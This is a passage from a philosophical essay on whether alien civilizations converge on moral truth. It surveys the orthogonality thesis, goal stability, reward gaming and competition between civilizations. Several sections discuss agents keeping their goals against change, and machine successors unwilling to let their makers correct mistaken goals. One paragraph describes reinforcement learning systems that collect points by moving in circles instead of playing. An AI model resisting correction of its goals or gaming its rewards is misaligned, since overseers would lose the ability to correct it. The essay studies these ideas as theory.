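from about 52% to 7%. These students would have been close to vegetarian. But when the researchers went through the receipts, they found only one student who had clearly switched to vegetarian food after the class. They concluded that many students had cut back a little. Across all the students, the correlation between condemning factory-farmed meat and buying meat was only −0.13.

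So much of the reduction probably came from students whose opinion of meat had not changed. Some may have disapproved of it already and needed a reminder, while others may have felt disgust, or noticed that people they liked were vegetarians. An ethics class can have these effects without students discovering a moral truth.

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, repeated the experiment with 730 students and addressed some of these doubts. Most of the teaching assistants ate meat this time, and only half of the students saw the video. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%. Among 113 students with usable receipts, meat fell from 30% to 23% of all purchases, while it stayed at about 30% among 226 students who had not taken the classes. The fall was about as large for students whose teaching assistants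 ate meat. It was smaller among students who didn't see the video, from 30% to 25%, and with so few students it only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

It is less clear how long such effects last. Andrew Jalil and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 215 students in economics classes. Half the classes learned how meat production affects the climate and how a vegetarian diet affects health. Meat fell from about 58% to 54% of these students' purchases, then returned to roughly its old level by the end of the academic year. But in a later paper covering three years, the same team estimated a lasting reduction of 5.6 percentage points relative to the control group. Because the students also learned about health, it is hard to say how much of the change came from moral concern. Other interventions also tend to have smaller effects. In 2025 Seth Green, Benny Smith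 and Maya Mathur pooled the randomized trials of ways to make people eat fewer animal products and found an average effect of less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

Meat was also a favourable topic for testing whether a moral argument changes conduct. Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose it partly because Californian students' opinions about it seemed unsettled, and because someone who decides to avoid meat can start at the next meal. On charity, students who had read the argument against luxuries were *less* inclined to say they would avoid spending heavily on them than students who had read about meat. They may have resented the argument, or understood better than the others how much they would have to give up. A civilization that learned a very demanding moral truth might react in the same way.

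### From students to other species

These results suggest that moral motivation is weak but real in one social species, at least when acting on it is mildly inconvenient. They don't settle whether moral judgment *necessarily* motivates. A professor who condemns eating meat but orders a steak may feel some guilt, which neither the surveys nor the receipts would show.

A weak motive could still matter a great deal over a very long time, depending on how well its effects last. Suppose that a yearly lesson reduces meat purchases by *s* points, that every lesson works as well as the first, and that a fraction *k* of the existing reduction survives from one year to the next. After many years the total reduction approaches

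*s* / (1 − *k*).

If *s* is 7 and *k* is 0.1, the total never gets above 8 points, however long the lessons continue. If *k* is 0.8, it reaches 35. For a long-lived civilization, then, whether its members turn their response to a moral argument into something permanent, such as a habit, a law or a way of raising children, matters more than how strongly they respond in the first week.

Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that ethicists may behave like other professors because people take their standards of conduct from those around them. If so, studies of individuals who learn something their neighbours don't know will underestimate what happens when everyone learns it. An ethicist surrounded by people who eat meat might find it easy to give up in a society where most people had stopped. The same conformity could keep a whole civilization doing something all its members privately think is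 wrong, because nobody wants to be the first to stop.

Beings who could alter their own desires would need even less motivation to do what they think is right. A student who thinks she ought to stop eating meat has to resist it at every meal. If she could remove the craving with a pill, she would need willpower only once. The second experiment is slight evidence that many people would take such an opportunity, at least if it required little of them. Near the end of the discussion, Schwitzgebel and colleagues invited the students to pledge anonymously to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. About 39% did so, and most of those who later reported pledging said they had kept their word. But people who can remove a craving can presumably remove guilt too, and someone who enjoys steak might prefer that. Human-descended civilizations could do either, and a 24-hour pledge is poor evidence about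 which they would choose.

We can infer still less about aliens. The lesson could appeal to feelings the students already had, such as sympathy for animals, guilt and a wish for other people's approval. A species with none of these feelings might understand the argument fully and still buy as much meat as before. Elliot and the psychopaths are the nearest human examples, but imperfect ones, because they grew up among people who did care and who taught them what to say. There could equally be a species that finds it painful to act against the conclusion of a good argument, as humans find it painful to be laughed at. Its members would act on their moral conclusions much more often than we do. With a larger survey of human ethics professors, we could measure more precisely how weak this motive is in humans, but we wouldn't learn which of these species is more common.

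## Applying the orthogonality thesis to aliens and their successors

The alien ethicists who recorded that dismantling the moon was wrong could reason as well as anyone, but they had no wish to act on their conclusions. If Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is true, such minds are possible at almost any level of intelligence. Bostrom proposed the thesis because he worried that an artificial intelligence far cleverer than any human might still want something worthless. But it covers agents of every kind, including aliens and whatever humans or aliens might build to succeed them. If a fleet of starships arrived, we would know that its builders were very intelligent, but we would need premises beyond the thesis to conclude that their intelligence was no evidence of what they wanted.

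### Bostrom's grounds for the thesis

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal. A highly intelligent machine might want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, or to calculate the decimals of pi forever. By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is useful whatever the end is. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind couldn't hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long.

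The orthogonality thesis would be false if any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is worth wanting and then want it. The Humean theory of motivation would rule this out, but Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on that theory. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have another desire strong enough to override that motivation, or it might be extremely intelligent and never acquire those beliefs. It might also work so differently from us that it had nothing we would recognise as beliefs or desires, and still be very good at achieving its goal.

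Bostrom even allows that there may be objective moral facts that necessarily motivate anyone who fully understands them. But an agent might reason perfectly about means and ends and still lack some other faculty needed to understand those facts. He compares such an agent to Parfit's man who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. The man may be irrational, but he could still be extremely good at planning.

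Applied to aliens, this reply places the failure at the discovery step instead of the motivation step. A species without the faculty would be excellent at engineering but unable to understand moral facts. Bostrom's argument requires only that such a species be possible. To predict what aliens are like, we would also need to know how often evolution produces the ability to plan without the ability to understand moral facts, which his argument doesn't address.

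### Whether anyone could build such minds

Bostrom's thesis concerns what is possible in principle, and he notes that giving a mind a particular goal might still be very difficult. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends the more practical claim that highly intelligent agents with almost any goal could exist in our universe, and that people who could build intelligent machines could probably give them a very wide range of goals. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complicated to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down.

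One of Armstrong's arguments starts from AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that can pursue any measurable goal. No real computer could run AIXI, but we can imagine an agent with its unlimited resources trying to design a practical machine that shared its goal. If the agent would succeed, such a machine is possible. Anyone who denies that such a machine is possible for a particular goal must also hold that an alien society could not build one in a million years of trying, and that evolution could never produce an effective creature with that goal. Armstrong also treats a whole society as an agent, so the denial implies that even a rich and determined society could not achieve the goal. He thinks this contradicts everything we know about human nature.

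Another argument involves what Armstrong calls an Oracle, a superintelligent machine that accurately answers questions about the world. Suppose we connect one to an agent of ordinary intelligence that wants paperclips. The agent asks which option would lead to the most paperclips and chooses it. Together they make up a superintelligent paperclip-maker. Anyone who rejects this conclusion would have to claim that Oracles are impossible or that agents with the wrong goals couldn't use them.

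This is a strong argument because civilizations already separate expertise from the choice of goals to some extent. A general with no gift for chemistry can order explosives from chemists. Even if learning chemistry somehow made the chemists kinder, the explosives would work just as well for the general. A civilization could therefore be very capable even if the people who decided its goals had learned little of what its experts knew.

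Armstrong also argues against the claim that all superintelligent machines designed by humans would end up with one of a small set of goals. Designers who noticed that their machines' goals were changing would try to stop it, and the claim is true only if every such attempt fails. He cites an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. But he accepts that he has not proved that, for every goal, we could build a machine with that goal, and his argument is weaker against the more modest claim that we could not build machines with some large categories of goals.

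### Why an agent might keep its goal

The goal-stability argument gives a reason to doubt that a civilization that started with a strange goal would outgrow it as it became wiser. Bostrom points out that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future, so an agent with almost any final goal has a reason to prevent that goal from changing.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines a paperclip-maker wondering whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and it still has only its present one. If V(*x*) is the number of paperclips it expects after doing *x*, it will change its goal only if

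V(change) > V(keep).

An agent whose goal is to make paperclips will usually keep that goal, even if it fully understands why others value ecosystems, because it would usually make fewer paperclips if it came to care about ecosystems too.

There are exceptions. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful machine threatens to destroy the paperclip-maker and every paperclip it can find unless the paperclip-maker adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. In return, the powerful machine offers to build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. Agreeing leads to more paperclips, so the paperclip-maker changes its goal. Bostrom mentions less dramatic cases. An agent might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, so that they would make deals with it.

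One of Bostrom's exceptions could apply even between civilizations that never meet. An agent might believe that similar agents exist elsewhere and that its own decisions are evidence of theirs. If it followed evidential decision theory, it would choose the option that, once chosen, would lead it to expect the best outcome. It might then adopt a goal that included the others' interests, because doing so would be evidence that they had included its interests in their goals. Like Cotton-Barratt's grand bargain, this could make distant civilizations' motives more alike even if there is no moral truth.

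The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip-maker couldn't rise above its narrow outlook and recognise a better goal. Häggström answered that if it did, its real goal had always been to make paperclips only until it found something worthier. He later admitted this answer is slightly circular, because it assumes a mind can have a stable, unconditional final goal, which is part of what the critics doubt.

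The answer also favours convergence in one way. An agent that wants the good *de dicto*, meaning that it wants to do whatever is worthiest, has as much reason to protect that desire as a paperclip-maker has to protect its own. Its particular aims would change as it learned more about ethics, but the desire behind them would stay the same. Goal stability therefore tends to preserve whatever final goals a civilization has when it becomes able to control them, whether they are strange or good.

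The argument applies less clearly to humans. Bostrom acknowledges that people often seem happy to let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what their values are. Someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, knowing that they will come to love the child for its own sake. Häggström's earlier paper, *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019), also examines messy human motives as a possible weakness in the theory. The paperclip-maker could test every proposed change against a single standard, but most people have many standards and sometimes weigh them differently from one day to the next.

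### Being able to question a goal and wanting to

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis for what they call instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. But people who fear superintelligent machines usually imagine general intelligence that exceeds human ability in almost every area, and ethical reflection is one of those areas. Müller and Cannon think that a human brought up to count grains of sand could reflect on this goal and abandon it, and they ask what would prevent a superintelligence from doing the same. One could say that it would be unable to reflect on its goals, would choose not to, would never revise them, or would revise them without acting on the result. They reply that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

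Dung answers that having an ability doesn't give an agent a motive to use it. A superintelligence might be the world's best moral reasoner, but if it wanted only paperclips, it would have no reason to change its goals to match its moral conclusions. In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) similarly treats moral reasoning, the intention to do what is right, and reflection on one's own moral principles as separate capacities.

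Häggström considers a machine whose only goal is to win at the board game Go. Müller and Cannon ask why it could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent but never realise that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Häggström replies that it depends on what "better" means. If it means "leads to more wins at Go", the claim about promises is false, and an intelligent machine should reject it as it would any other false claim. If "better" means something independent of the machine's goal, such as "leads to less suffering", the machine can see that the claim is true without caring about it.

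This reply works well for a machine with one fixed goal, but we have much less reason to expect evolved aliens to have one. Häggström suggests that humans change their goals because they are confused about what they ultimately want, rather than because they are especially intelligent. He may be right, but such confusion gives people a motive to think about what to want. Creatures can evolve without understanding their own motives, so evolved aliens may well be confused in the same way.

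Dung offers two explanations for why humans might revise their final goals when a superintelligence would not. One is that our final goals are actually basic drives, such as the drives for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This isn't very convincing, since people also want justice or knowledge for its own sake, and some have starved themselves for a political cause. The other is that intelligence and goals may be independent in machines but not in humans, because training determines a machine's goals separately from its reasoning. That may be right, but it defends the thesis only for machines, and biological aliens might still revise their final goals as humans do.

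### Moral truth as a route to shared goals

Häggström also says his argument would fail if there were an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn it, and knowing it would make any such agent act on it. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. If it held, a superintelligent paperclip-maker would stop making paperclips, unless morality required making them. The blog post *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* relies on a similar combination of views. Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order but thinks we should give it some probability.

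Dung replies that internalism limits only what counts as a moral judgment, as in the case of the unmotivated professor of moral philosophy. It would not rule out a machine that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips.

This defeats the argument from ordinary internalism. But Häggström's Tall Order is a stronger claim, since it requires moral knowledge to *compel* action, while internalists usually claim only that a moral judgment brings some motive. As a claim about how minds work, the Tall Order would rule out superintelligent paperclip-makers. It would also be false if even one sufficiently intelligent agent knew the moral truth and ignored it. The five-step argument for convergence requires only that civilizations *tend* to discover moral truths and act on them, so someone could reject the Tall Order and still expect most civilizations to converge.

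Sekatskaya (2026) defends a view of this kind in *Against Coercion*. Like Parfit, Sekatskaya compares moral truths with mathematical ones, which humans, aliens and machines could all discover. If the comparison holds, Sekatskaya thinks humans and machines have "a decent chance" of agreeing about values, but agreement isn't certain because we don't know what the truths are or how anyone discovers them. Sekatskaya also denies that recognising an obligation forces anyone to fulfil it, since a free agent can break a moral law, unlike a physical one. So the argument gives some support to convergence in belief, but much less to convergence in outcome.

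Agreeing with humans about morality would not necessarily make the aliens safe to meet. Bostrom has considered the possibility that the true morality is a form of hedonism. A superintelligence that acted on it might convert all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains would be very inefficient by that standard. As a compromise, he suggested using almost everything to maximise pleasure but leaving humans a preserve, perhaps the Milky Way.

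### Whether intelligence and values grow together

The arguments so far assume that a mind could become highly intelligent first and acquire its values separately. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, questions this. He explores the possibility that learning to respond well to evidence and learning to respond well to other people's interests have a common root, so that removing either ability would damage the other. Some of his evidence comes from research on psychopaths, which finds that they have trouble with attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad consequences, even for themselves, despite their popular image as cold and brilliant planners.

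Railton also argues that a manipulative person can do well by exploiting people who trust each other, but a society of such people would be bad at gaining knowledge. In experiments called trust games, players can gain by trusting each other but risk losing out if the other player is selfish. People with manipulative personalities are more likely to play in the purely self-interested way that is best according to simple economic models. No known human community plays that way on the whole, and the communities that cooperate best to increase their abilities depart from it most. Similarly, Railton argues that self-driving cars that share what they learn would become safe drivers much faster than cars that keep their data secret to gain an advantage.

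Dung replies that moral ability doesn't bring moral motivation. This is correct, but part of Railton's evidence concerns how people behave, not just what they understand. If Railton is right about communities, members of most spacefaring species probably have strong motives to be honest and cooperate with each other.

However, those motives need not extend to outsiders. Human communities have often cooperated closely among themselves while treating outsiders cruelly, and a hive might find this even easier. Railton's argument makes it more likely that aliens have some moral motives, but it doesn't show that those motives would protect us.

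In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues from biology that knowledge and values evolved together. An animal that spits out a bitter berry avoids poison without knowing any chemistry. The bitterness is both a bad experience and a kind of prediction that the berry will make the animal ill. Likewise, eyesight directs an animal's attention to dangers and opportunities rather than giving it a neutral picture of everything in front of it. Values therefore help determine what an animal notices and learns.

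Heylighen thinks that intelligence in the real world couldn't work otherwise. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, so there are about

30^60 ≈ 4 × 10^88

possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. No mind could examine them all, and the world outside chess is far more complicated. An intelligent agent therefore needs a sense of what is relevant. Heylighen concludes that an agent that ignored everything except a single goal would be overwhelmed by possibilities and could never take over the world to make paperclips.

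The calculation shows that every intelligent agent needs shortcuts, but it doesn't show that the shortcuts must serve many values, or good ones. AlphaZero, a program that Müller and Cannon mention, learned from experience which chess positions are promising. It plays far better than any human, and its only aim is to win. Heylighen could answer that chess is a small and closed world, but he would still need to explain why a paperclip-maker couldn't learn which features of a larger world matter for making paperclips.

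Heylighen's biological claim is more useful for predicting what aliens are like. He points out that evolved creatures have many values rather than one goal that governs everything they do. These values evolved to deal with different problems, and they often conflict. Someone trying to lose weight, for example, may abandon the diet when hungry enough. Heylighen regards this inconsistency as an advantage, because competing values keep each other from going to extremes. But all of these values evolved because they helped a particular species survive and reproduce. If aliens evolved under very different conditions, their values could be as closely connected to their intelligence as ours are and still be nothing like ours.

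### Possible minds and common minds

Railton and Heylighen mainly discuss what intelligent agents are *likely* to want, while the orthogonality thesis concerns what they *could* want. The two are easy to confuse. According to the forum post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, Armstrong's wording could mean that almost any motivation can be combined with high intelligence or, more naturally, that high intelligence is almost equally likely to occur with any motivation. The post also criticizes Armstrong for arguing only against a very strong form of convergence, on which all the superintelligences that humans design would have one of a few goals.

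Armstrong's arguments support the claim about possibility. If an ideal designer could build a machine whose only goal was to count sand, then such machines are possible. It doesn't follow that anyone would want to build one, or that a mind nobody designed would be likely to have such a goal.

Bostrom doesn't expect aliens' goals to be random, because aliens would be products of evolution. He writes that it wouldn't be very surprising if they had motives concerning food, air, temperature, injury, disease, predators, reproduction or their young. Members of a social species might also be loyal to their group, resent those who take without contributing, and care about their reputations. He argues that a machine's motives could be far less humanlike than an alien's, since an artificial mind need not care about any of these things for their own sake.

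Alien civilizations are a selected sample of possible minds. Creatures that cared only about counting sand would have left no descendants, and creatures that couldn't cooperate would never have built a radio telescope. This selection makes it less surprising if their values overlap with ours, whether or not there are moral truths. But it mostly removes minds that couldn't survive or do science, and Darwin's bees and the lion-like aliens who don't care about other males' cubs might well do both.

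Evolution probably also gives creatures some ability to revise their goals. The paperclip-maker has only one standard for judging a proposed change, but an alien that loves its young, hates cheats and wants to understand the world has several. It might decide that its treatment of strangers is a kind of cheating, and so use one value to correct another. This makes the goal-stability argument weaker for evolved minds. But revision could still take two species in different directions, because each starts with its own mixture of values.

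Häggström, developing a suggestion by Armstrong, pictures an agent that revises its goal as following a path through the space of possible goals. We can then ask where such paths end. If the Tall Order holds, they all end at the goal that morality prescribes, or at a few equally good ones. On a strong reading of the orthogonality thesis, nearly every goal is a possible end point. There may also be an intermediate number of end points, each attracting agents that start near it, or the paths might never settle.

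If reflection has several possible end points, but not a great many, evolved species might all start close enough to one of them to finish there, while a paperclip-maker would start elsewhere and stay there. Bostrom thinks of human minds as a small, tight cluster in the space of possible minds. The orthogonality thesis doesn't settle whether evolved aliens belong to a larger cluster that includes us, or whether reflection leads that whole cluster to the same place, and we would need to know both to estimate how likely convergence is.

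### Successors with fixed goals

A species that can build intelligent machines can create minds that evolution would never have produced. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to make an artificial intelligence with a simple goal, such as calculating the decimals of pi, than one with values like ours. A biological civilization with complex, revisable values might therefore hand control to successors with simple, fixed goals.

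Its designers might not intend this. Dung argues that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some kinds of behaviour, already shows a limited form of orthogonality, because researchers can train a system to become very good at earning almost any kind of reward. Systems that learn to play video games often find ways to collect points without playing well, such as moving in circles indefinitely. Dung leaves open whether this would hold for a system that could solve a wide range of real-world problems, since some rewards might be useless for teaching such general abilities.

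Other successors might keep their makers' values. Bostrom suggests that a detailed digital copy of a human brain could inherit the original person's motives, although copying or later improvement could corrupt them. The same would apply to an alien who became digital. We therefore can't infer a civilization's goals just from its members being artificial. We would need to know what kind of creatures made them and how.

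Sekatskaya asks whether a superintelligence that had acquired a moral sense would remove it to become more effective. Most people would refuse, even for a large reward, to take a hypothetical "Psychopathy Pill" that would make them stop caring about babies and perhaps enjoy killing them, because they already care about babies. Sekatskaya thinks a superintelligence might likewise refuse to delete its moral sense if it genuinely identified with its values and could act as a free agent, so goal stability could also preserve morality.

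The argument works only if the successor already has a moral sense. If its designers gave it an unrelated goal, goal stability would lead it to refuse a pill that would make it care about babies. A lot may therefore depend on whether a civilization reflects before or after it learns to build minds with fixed goals. A species that had already worked out its ethics could try to pass on the results, but one that built its successors too early might give them a goal it would later have rejected. The successors would not want to correct the mistake.

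### A numerical example

Suppose, for illustration, that there are a million possible final goals and that a highly intelligent mind could have any of them, as the orthogonality thesis holds. Suppose also that exactly one of these goals is morally correct and that a thousand civilizations exist. If each civilization got its goal at random, the chance that at least one had the correct goal would be about 0.1%, and the chance that at least two shared a goal would be about 39%.

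But civilizations don't get their goals at random. Let *c* be the proportion of species whose reflection leads them to the correct goal, and *f* the proportion that hand control to successors. Let *r* be the chance that the successors of a species with the correct goal keep it. If a species that misses the correct goal never has successors that find it, and if species are equally likely to hand over control whether or not they have found it, the proportion of civilizations that end up with the correct goal is

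*c* × (1 − *f* + *f* × *r*).

| | *c* | *f* | *r* | Civilizations with the correct goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection works and successors keep its results | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 855 of 1,000 |
| Reflection works but successors rarely keep its results | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 252 of 1,000 |
| Reflection never leads to the correct goal | 0 | any | any | 0 of 1,000 |

The orthogonality thesis is equally true in all three cases, because the same minds are possible in each. Most civilizations converge in motive in the first case, about a quarter do in the second, and none reach the moral truth in the third. If the other civilizations in the third case all had different goals, there would be no convergence at all. Learning that the thesis is true therefore gives us no reason to think one of these cases more likely than another. It should change someone's mind only if they thought that intelligence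 alone guaranteed good goals.

In the second case, better reflection would make little difference. Even if every species found the correct goal, the number of civilizations that end up with it would rise only from 252 to 280. If 90% of successors kept their makers' goal instead of 10%, the number would rise from 252 to 828.

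## Tracing the path from moral motives to what a civilization does

So far we have treated each civilization as a single agent with one final goal. A real civilization probably contains billions of members with mixed motives. Even if many of them know the moral truth and care about it somewhat, that concern has to compete with their other desires and with the desires of members who don't share it.

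### Why realism may weaken moral motives

In Forethought's essay on convergence, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that realism makes shared moral belief more likely but shared motivation less so. They compare it with subjectivism, the view that what is good depends on what each person wants, perhaps after reflection. If subjectivism is true, people who learn what is good learn something fairly close to what they already wanted, but different people learn different things. If realism is true, everyone who gets the answer right gets the same answer, but they may not like it.

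Suppose you are buying your partner a birthday present, and you suspect that after countless years of reflection you could no longer justify giving your partner's interests special weight. You would probably buy the present anyway. Hearing the arguments might not change your mind either, because an argument that would persuade someone after a million years of thought may have no effect on them today. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare presenting such an argument now to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

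People who might be moved by the truth can also avoid hearing it. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it, not whether it is mistaken. People with superintelligent advisers might do the same, asking for the best possible version of their religion or environmentalism and never questioning its premises.

This argument is plausible about humans, but showing that moral truth is independent of our wants isn't enough to show that it is probably far from them. A food's nutritional value doesn't depend on whether anyone likes it, yet animals mostly like what nourishes them because natural selection favored those that did. If survival is good, as Enoch supposes, or pleasure is, as Sinhababu argues, the moral truth starts out close to what every evolved species wants. It might seem strange only when a civilization becomes powerful enough to take it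 to extremes, for example by converting whole galaxies into whatever feels pleasure most efficiently.

The argument also relies on what people are like now. A species whose members strongly wanted the good *de dicto* (whatever it turned out to be) would have no reason to avoid the moral truth, and would change its plans on learning it, however strange it was. It could still come to believe a false moral theory, but then it would have failed to discover the truth rather than to act on it. So the argument gives reason to doubt that *humans* would act on a strange moral truth, and applies to aliens only if their motives resemble ours in this respect.

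Evolution probably favours attachments to particular things, such as food and offspring, over a general desire for whatever is best. But a human-descended civilization might acquire that desire later. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider the possibility that people who care about distant generations will save more and perhaps have more children, and so eventually own most of the wealth. They point out that patient misers and fanatics would benefit in the same way, and that the most important decisions might come before patient people had accumulated that wealth.

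If people avoid unwelcome moral truths, fewer civilizations will discover them, but a larger share of those that do will want to act on them. Suppose 20 out of 100 civilizations want the good *de dicto*, meaning they want to do what is good, whatever it turns out to be, and all 20 discover the moral truth. A quarter of the other 80 come across it by accident. Then 40 civilizations know the truth, and half of them want the good *de dicto*, compared with a fifth of all civilizations.

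### Whether wealth makes a weak motive enough

A civilization that can settle other galaxies will be extremely rich, which might make up for weak moral concern. Most selfish desires are easy to satisfy, at least partly. Someone with a single loaf of bread will eat it, but someone with a million loaves need only be mildly generous to give nearly all of them away. If people care even slightly about the good, and this concern never runs out, they might eventually spend almost everything on it.

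The rich show little sign of this today. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5% return. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Future technology would also provide new ways to spend a fortune on oneself. Someone might want 2,000 happy copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000, collect galaxies just to own them, or want more monuments than a rival has. As people get richer, they spend a larger share of their money on the desires that are hardest to satisfy, and those may have nothing to do with morality.

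### Decisions that cannot be undone

People who are slow to act on a moral truth may be too late. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* argues that several events with extremely long-lasting effects are fairly likely within our lifetimes, including the creation of institutions enforced by artificial general intelligence, a global concentration of power, the settlement of space and the first immortal beings.

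Some of these events would stop values from changing in the ways they have in the past. Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them, and because written instructions get lost or lose some of their meaning. Rulers who never died could keep their values in force indefinitely, and so could machines that copied a set of values without error. This would be good if the civilization had already found the moral truth, but very bad if it only found the truth a century later.

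Settling space has a similar effect. Suppose a civilization sends out settlers at 99% of the speed of light and learns 100 years later that it gave them the wrong instructions. A correction travelling at the speed of light would reach them 10,000 years after they left, when they were 9,900 light years away. Even then, settlers with stable final goals might not be willing to obey it.

### Competition that rewards expansion

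Competition can take a civilization in a direction that almost no one in it would have chosen, even if nobody makes a bad decision. Assadi calls this an "evolutionary future". The rise of agriculture is the main historical example. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming.

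Competition can also change what people value. If digital minds can copy and modify themselves, those that work hardest may multiply fastest, and traits that don't help them compete may disappear. A later generation might stop the competition and choose its future freely, but by then its values would be a product of the competition.

Assadi describes three conditions that could prevent this: a world government, strong coordination among independent powers, or such an advantage for defenders that each society can ignore the others. If competition always prevails when all three are absent, then

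P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination | no world government) × P(no defensive advantage | neither of the others).

If each of these probabilities were 50%, the chance of an evolutionary future would be at least 12.5%. Assadi doesn't defend any particular figure, but the formula shows that someone who dismisses the possibility must be very confident that at least one of the three conditions will hold.

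Coordination can't solve every problem of this kind. Carlsmith, in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (2025), separates two problems that people often confuse. In the first, everyone loses by competing. A utilitarian and a paperclip-maker racing to settle the universe might both burn huge amounts of fuel, and both would gain by agreeing to slow down. In the second, some competitors have values that give them an advantage. Carlsmith imagines "locusts", beings that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. They might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. An agreement to slow down would not appeal to them, because they don't regard the burning as a waste.

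The only remedy may be to stop anyone from creating such beings, or to keep them weak. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require a good deal of this control, but he also finds it frightening, because a power able to suppress every dangerous set of values could become a tyranny or end all growth and experimentation.

Assadi credits the researcher Lukas Finnveden with the point that a civilization that solved the problem at home might face it again when it meets aliens. When an audience member raised the same worry, Carlsmith accepted that a civilization would lose to fully developed power-seeking aliens or end up in a wasteful arms race with them, but he guessed that probably none are close enough to meet.

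Distance might also make this competition less dangerous than competition at home. Suppose that whoever reaches a galaxy first can keep it, and that locusts travel 1% faster than everyone else. If locusts and their rivals leave the same planet at the same time, the locusts get every galaxy. If they leave at the same time from planets far apart, the locusts get only about 50.2% of the distance between the two planets. A small advantage that is decisive among neighbours therefore makes almost no difference against a distant civilization, at least if defending a galaxy is easier than conquering it, since otherwise the border between them will not hold.

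### Rulers who never reflected

People can also gain an advantage from not thinking about morality. In Carlsmith's example, the most effective strategy for gaining power involves a lot of suffering. Someone who thought about the suffering would be horrified and choose another strategy. Someone who never thinks about it uses the strategy and wins, even though they might have excellent moral judgment.

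The number of people in power matters too. Suppose one person in 1,000 has found the moral truth and wants to act on it. If people reach power at random, a group of ten rulers has only about a 1% chance of including such a person, but a group of 10,000 almost certainly does. The chance for a small group might be even lower, since people who seek absolute power are probably not a random sample.

Including such people in a large ruling group doesn't guarantee them any influence. As Moorhouse and MacAskill note, a majority might ban something only the minority values. To have much effect on the future, a small minority needs resources of its own or something to bargain with.

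### Trade between moral factions

A civilization might produce a very good future even if most of its members never accept the correct moral view, as long as the minority who do can bargain with the rest. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is more likely than nearly everyone coming to agree, and they include minorities as small as one person in a million. They compare such a minority to a rich collector who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. The collector may own a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, but he can buy nearly all of these coins because most of their owners would rather have the money.

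Moral factions could make similar deals. Suppose most people want a pleasant, familiar society near home, while a few utilitarians want to create as much happiness as possible anywhere in the universe. If the majority took the Milky Way and the utilitarians took all the other galaxies within reach, each group would get almost everything it wanted.

This deal works because the majority is easily satisfied. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, suggests that humans are generally like this, since we would much rather be certain of one galaxy than have a 1% chance of 100. But if both factions always want more, every galaxy one receives is a loss to the other. They can gain much from trade only if the same resources can serve both aims, as with the beings who were both very blissful and very wise.

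Similar values can make trade harder. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but worship different gods, and Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Annie probably has more to gain by trading with Claudia than with Bob, because neither Annie nor Bob values a temple to the other's god. Likewise, if humans and aliens agreed that bliss is the only good but disagreed about which experiences are blissful, they might have less to offer each other than two species that shared no values.

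We therefore need to know how much of the civilization's resources the holders of the correct view would control before any trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess, very roughly, that altruists would be about ten times as common among people whose desires never run out as in the whole population. If one person in 1,000 is altruistic, altruists would make up about 1% of that group. Trade with easily satisfied people might greatly increase the altruists' share of resources, but trade with the other 99% of the group might hardly increase it.

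### Weak concerns that everyone shares

Trade can achieve far more if nearly everyone cares about the same good, even if only a little. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives the example of a world with $100 trillion to spend. People can spend it on their basic needs, private projects such as simulations of themselves, or a good everyone values, such as new, flourishing civilizations. Per dollar, each person values their own private projects five billion times as much as the shared good, and doesn't value other people's projects at all.

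| Who decides | Basic needs | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, each acting alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

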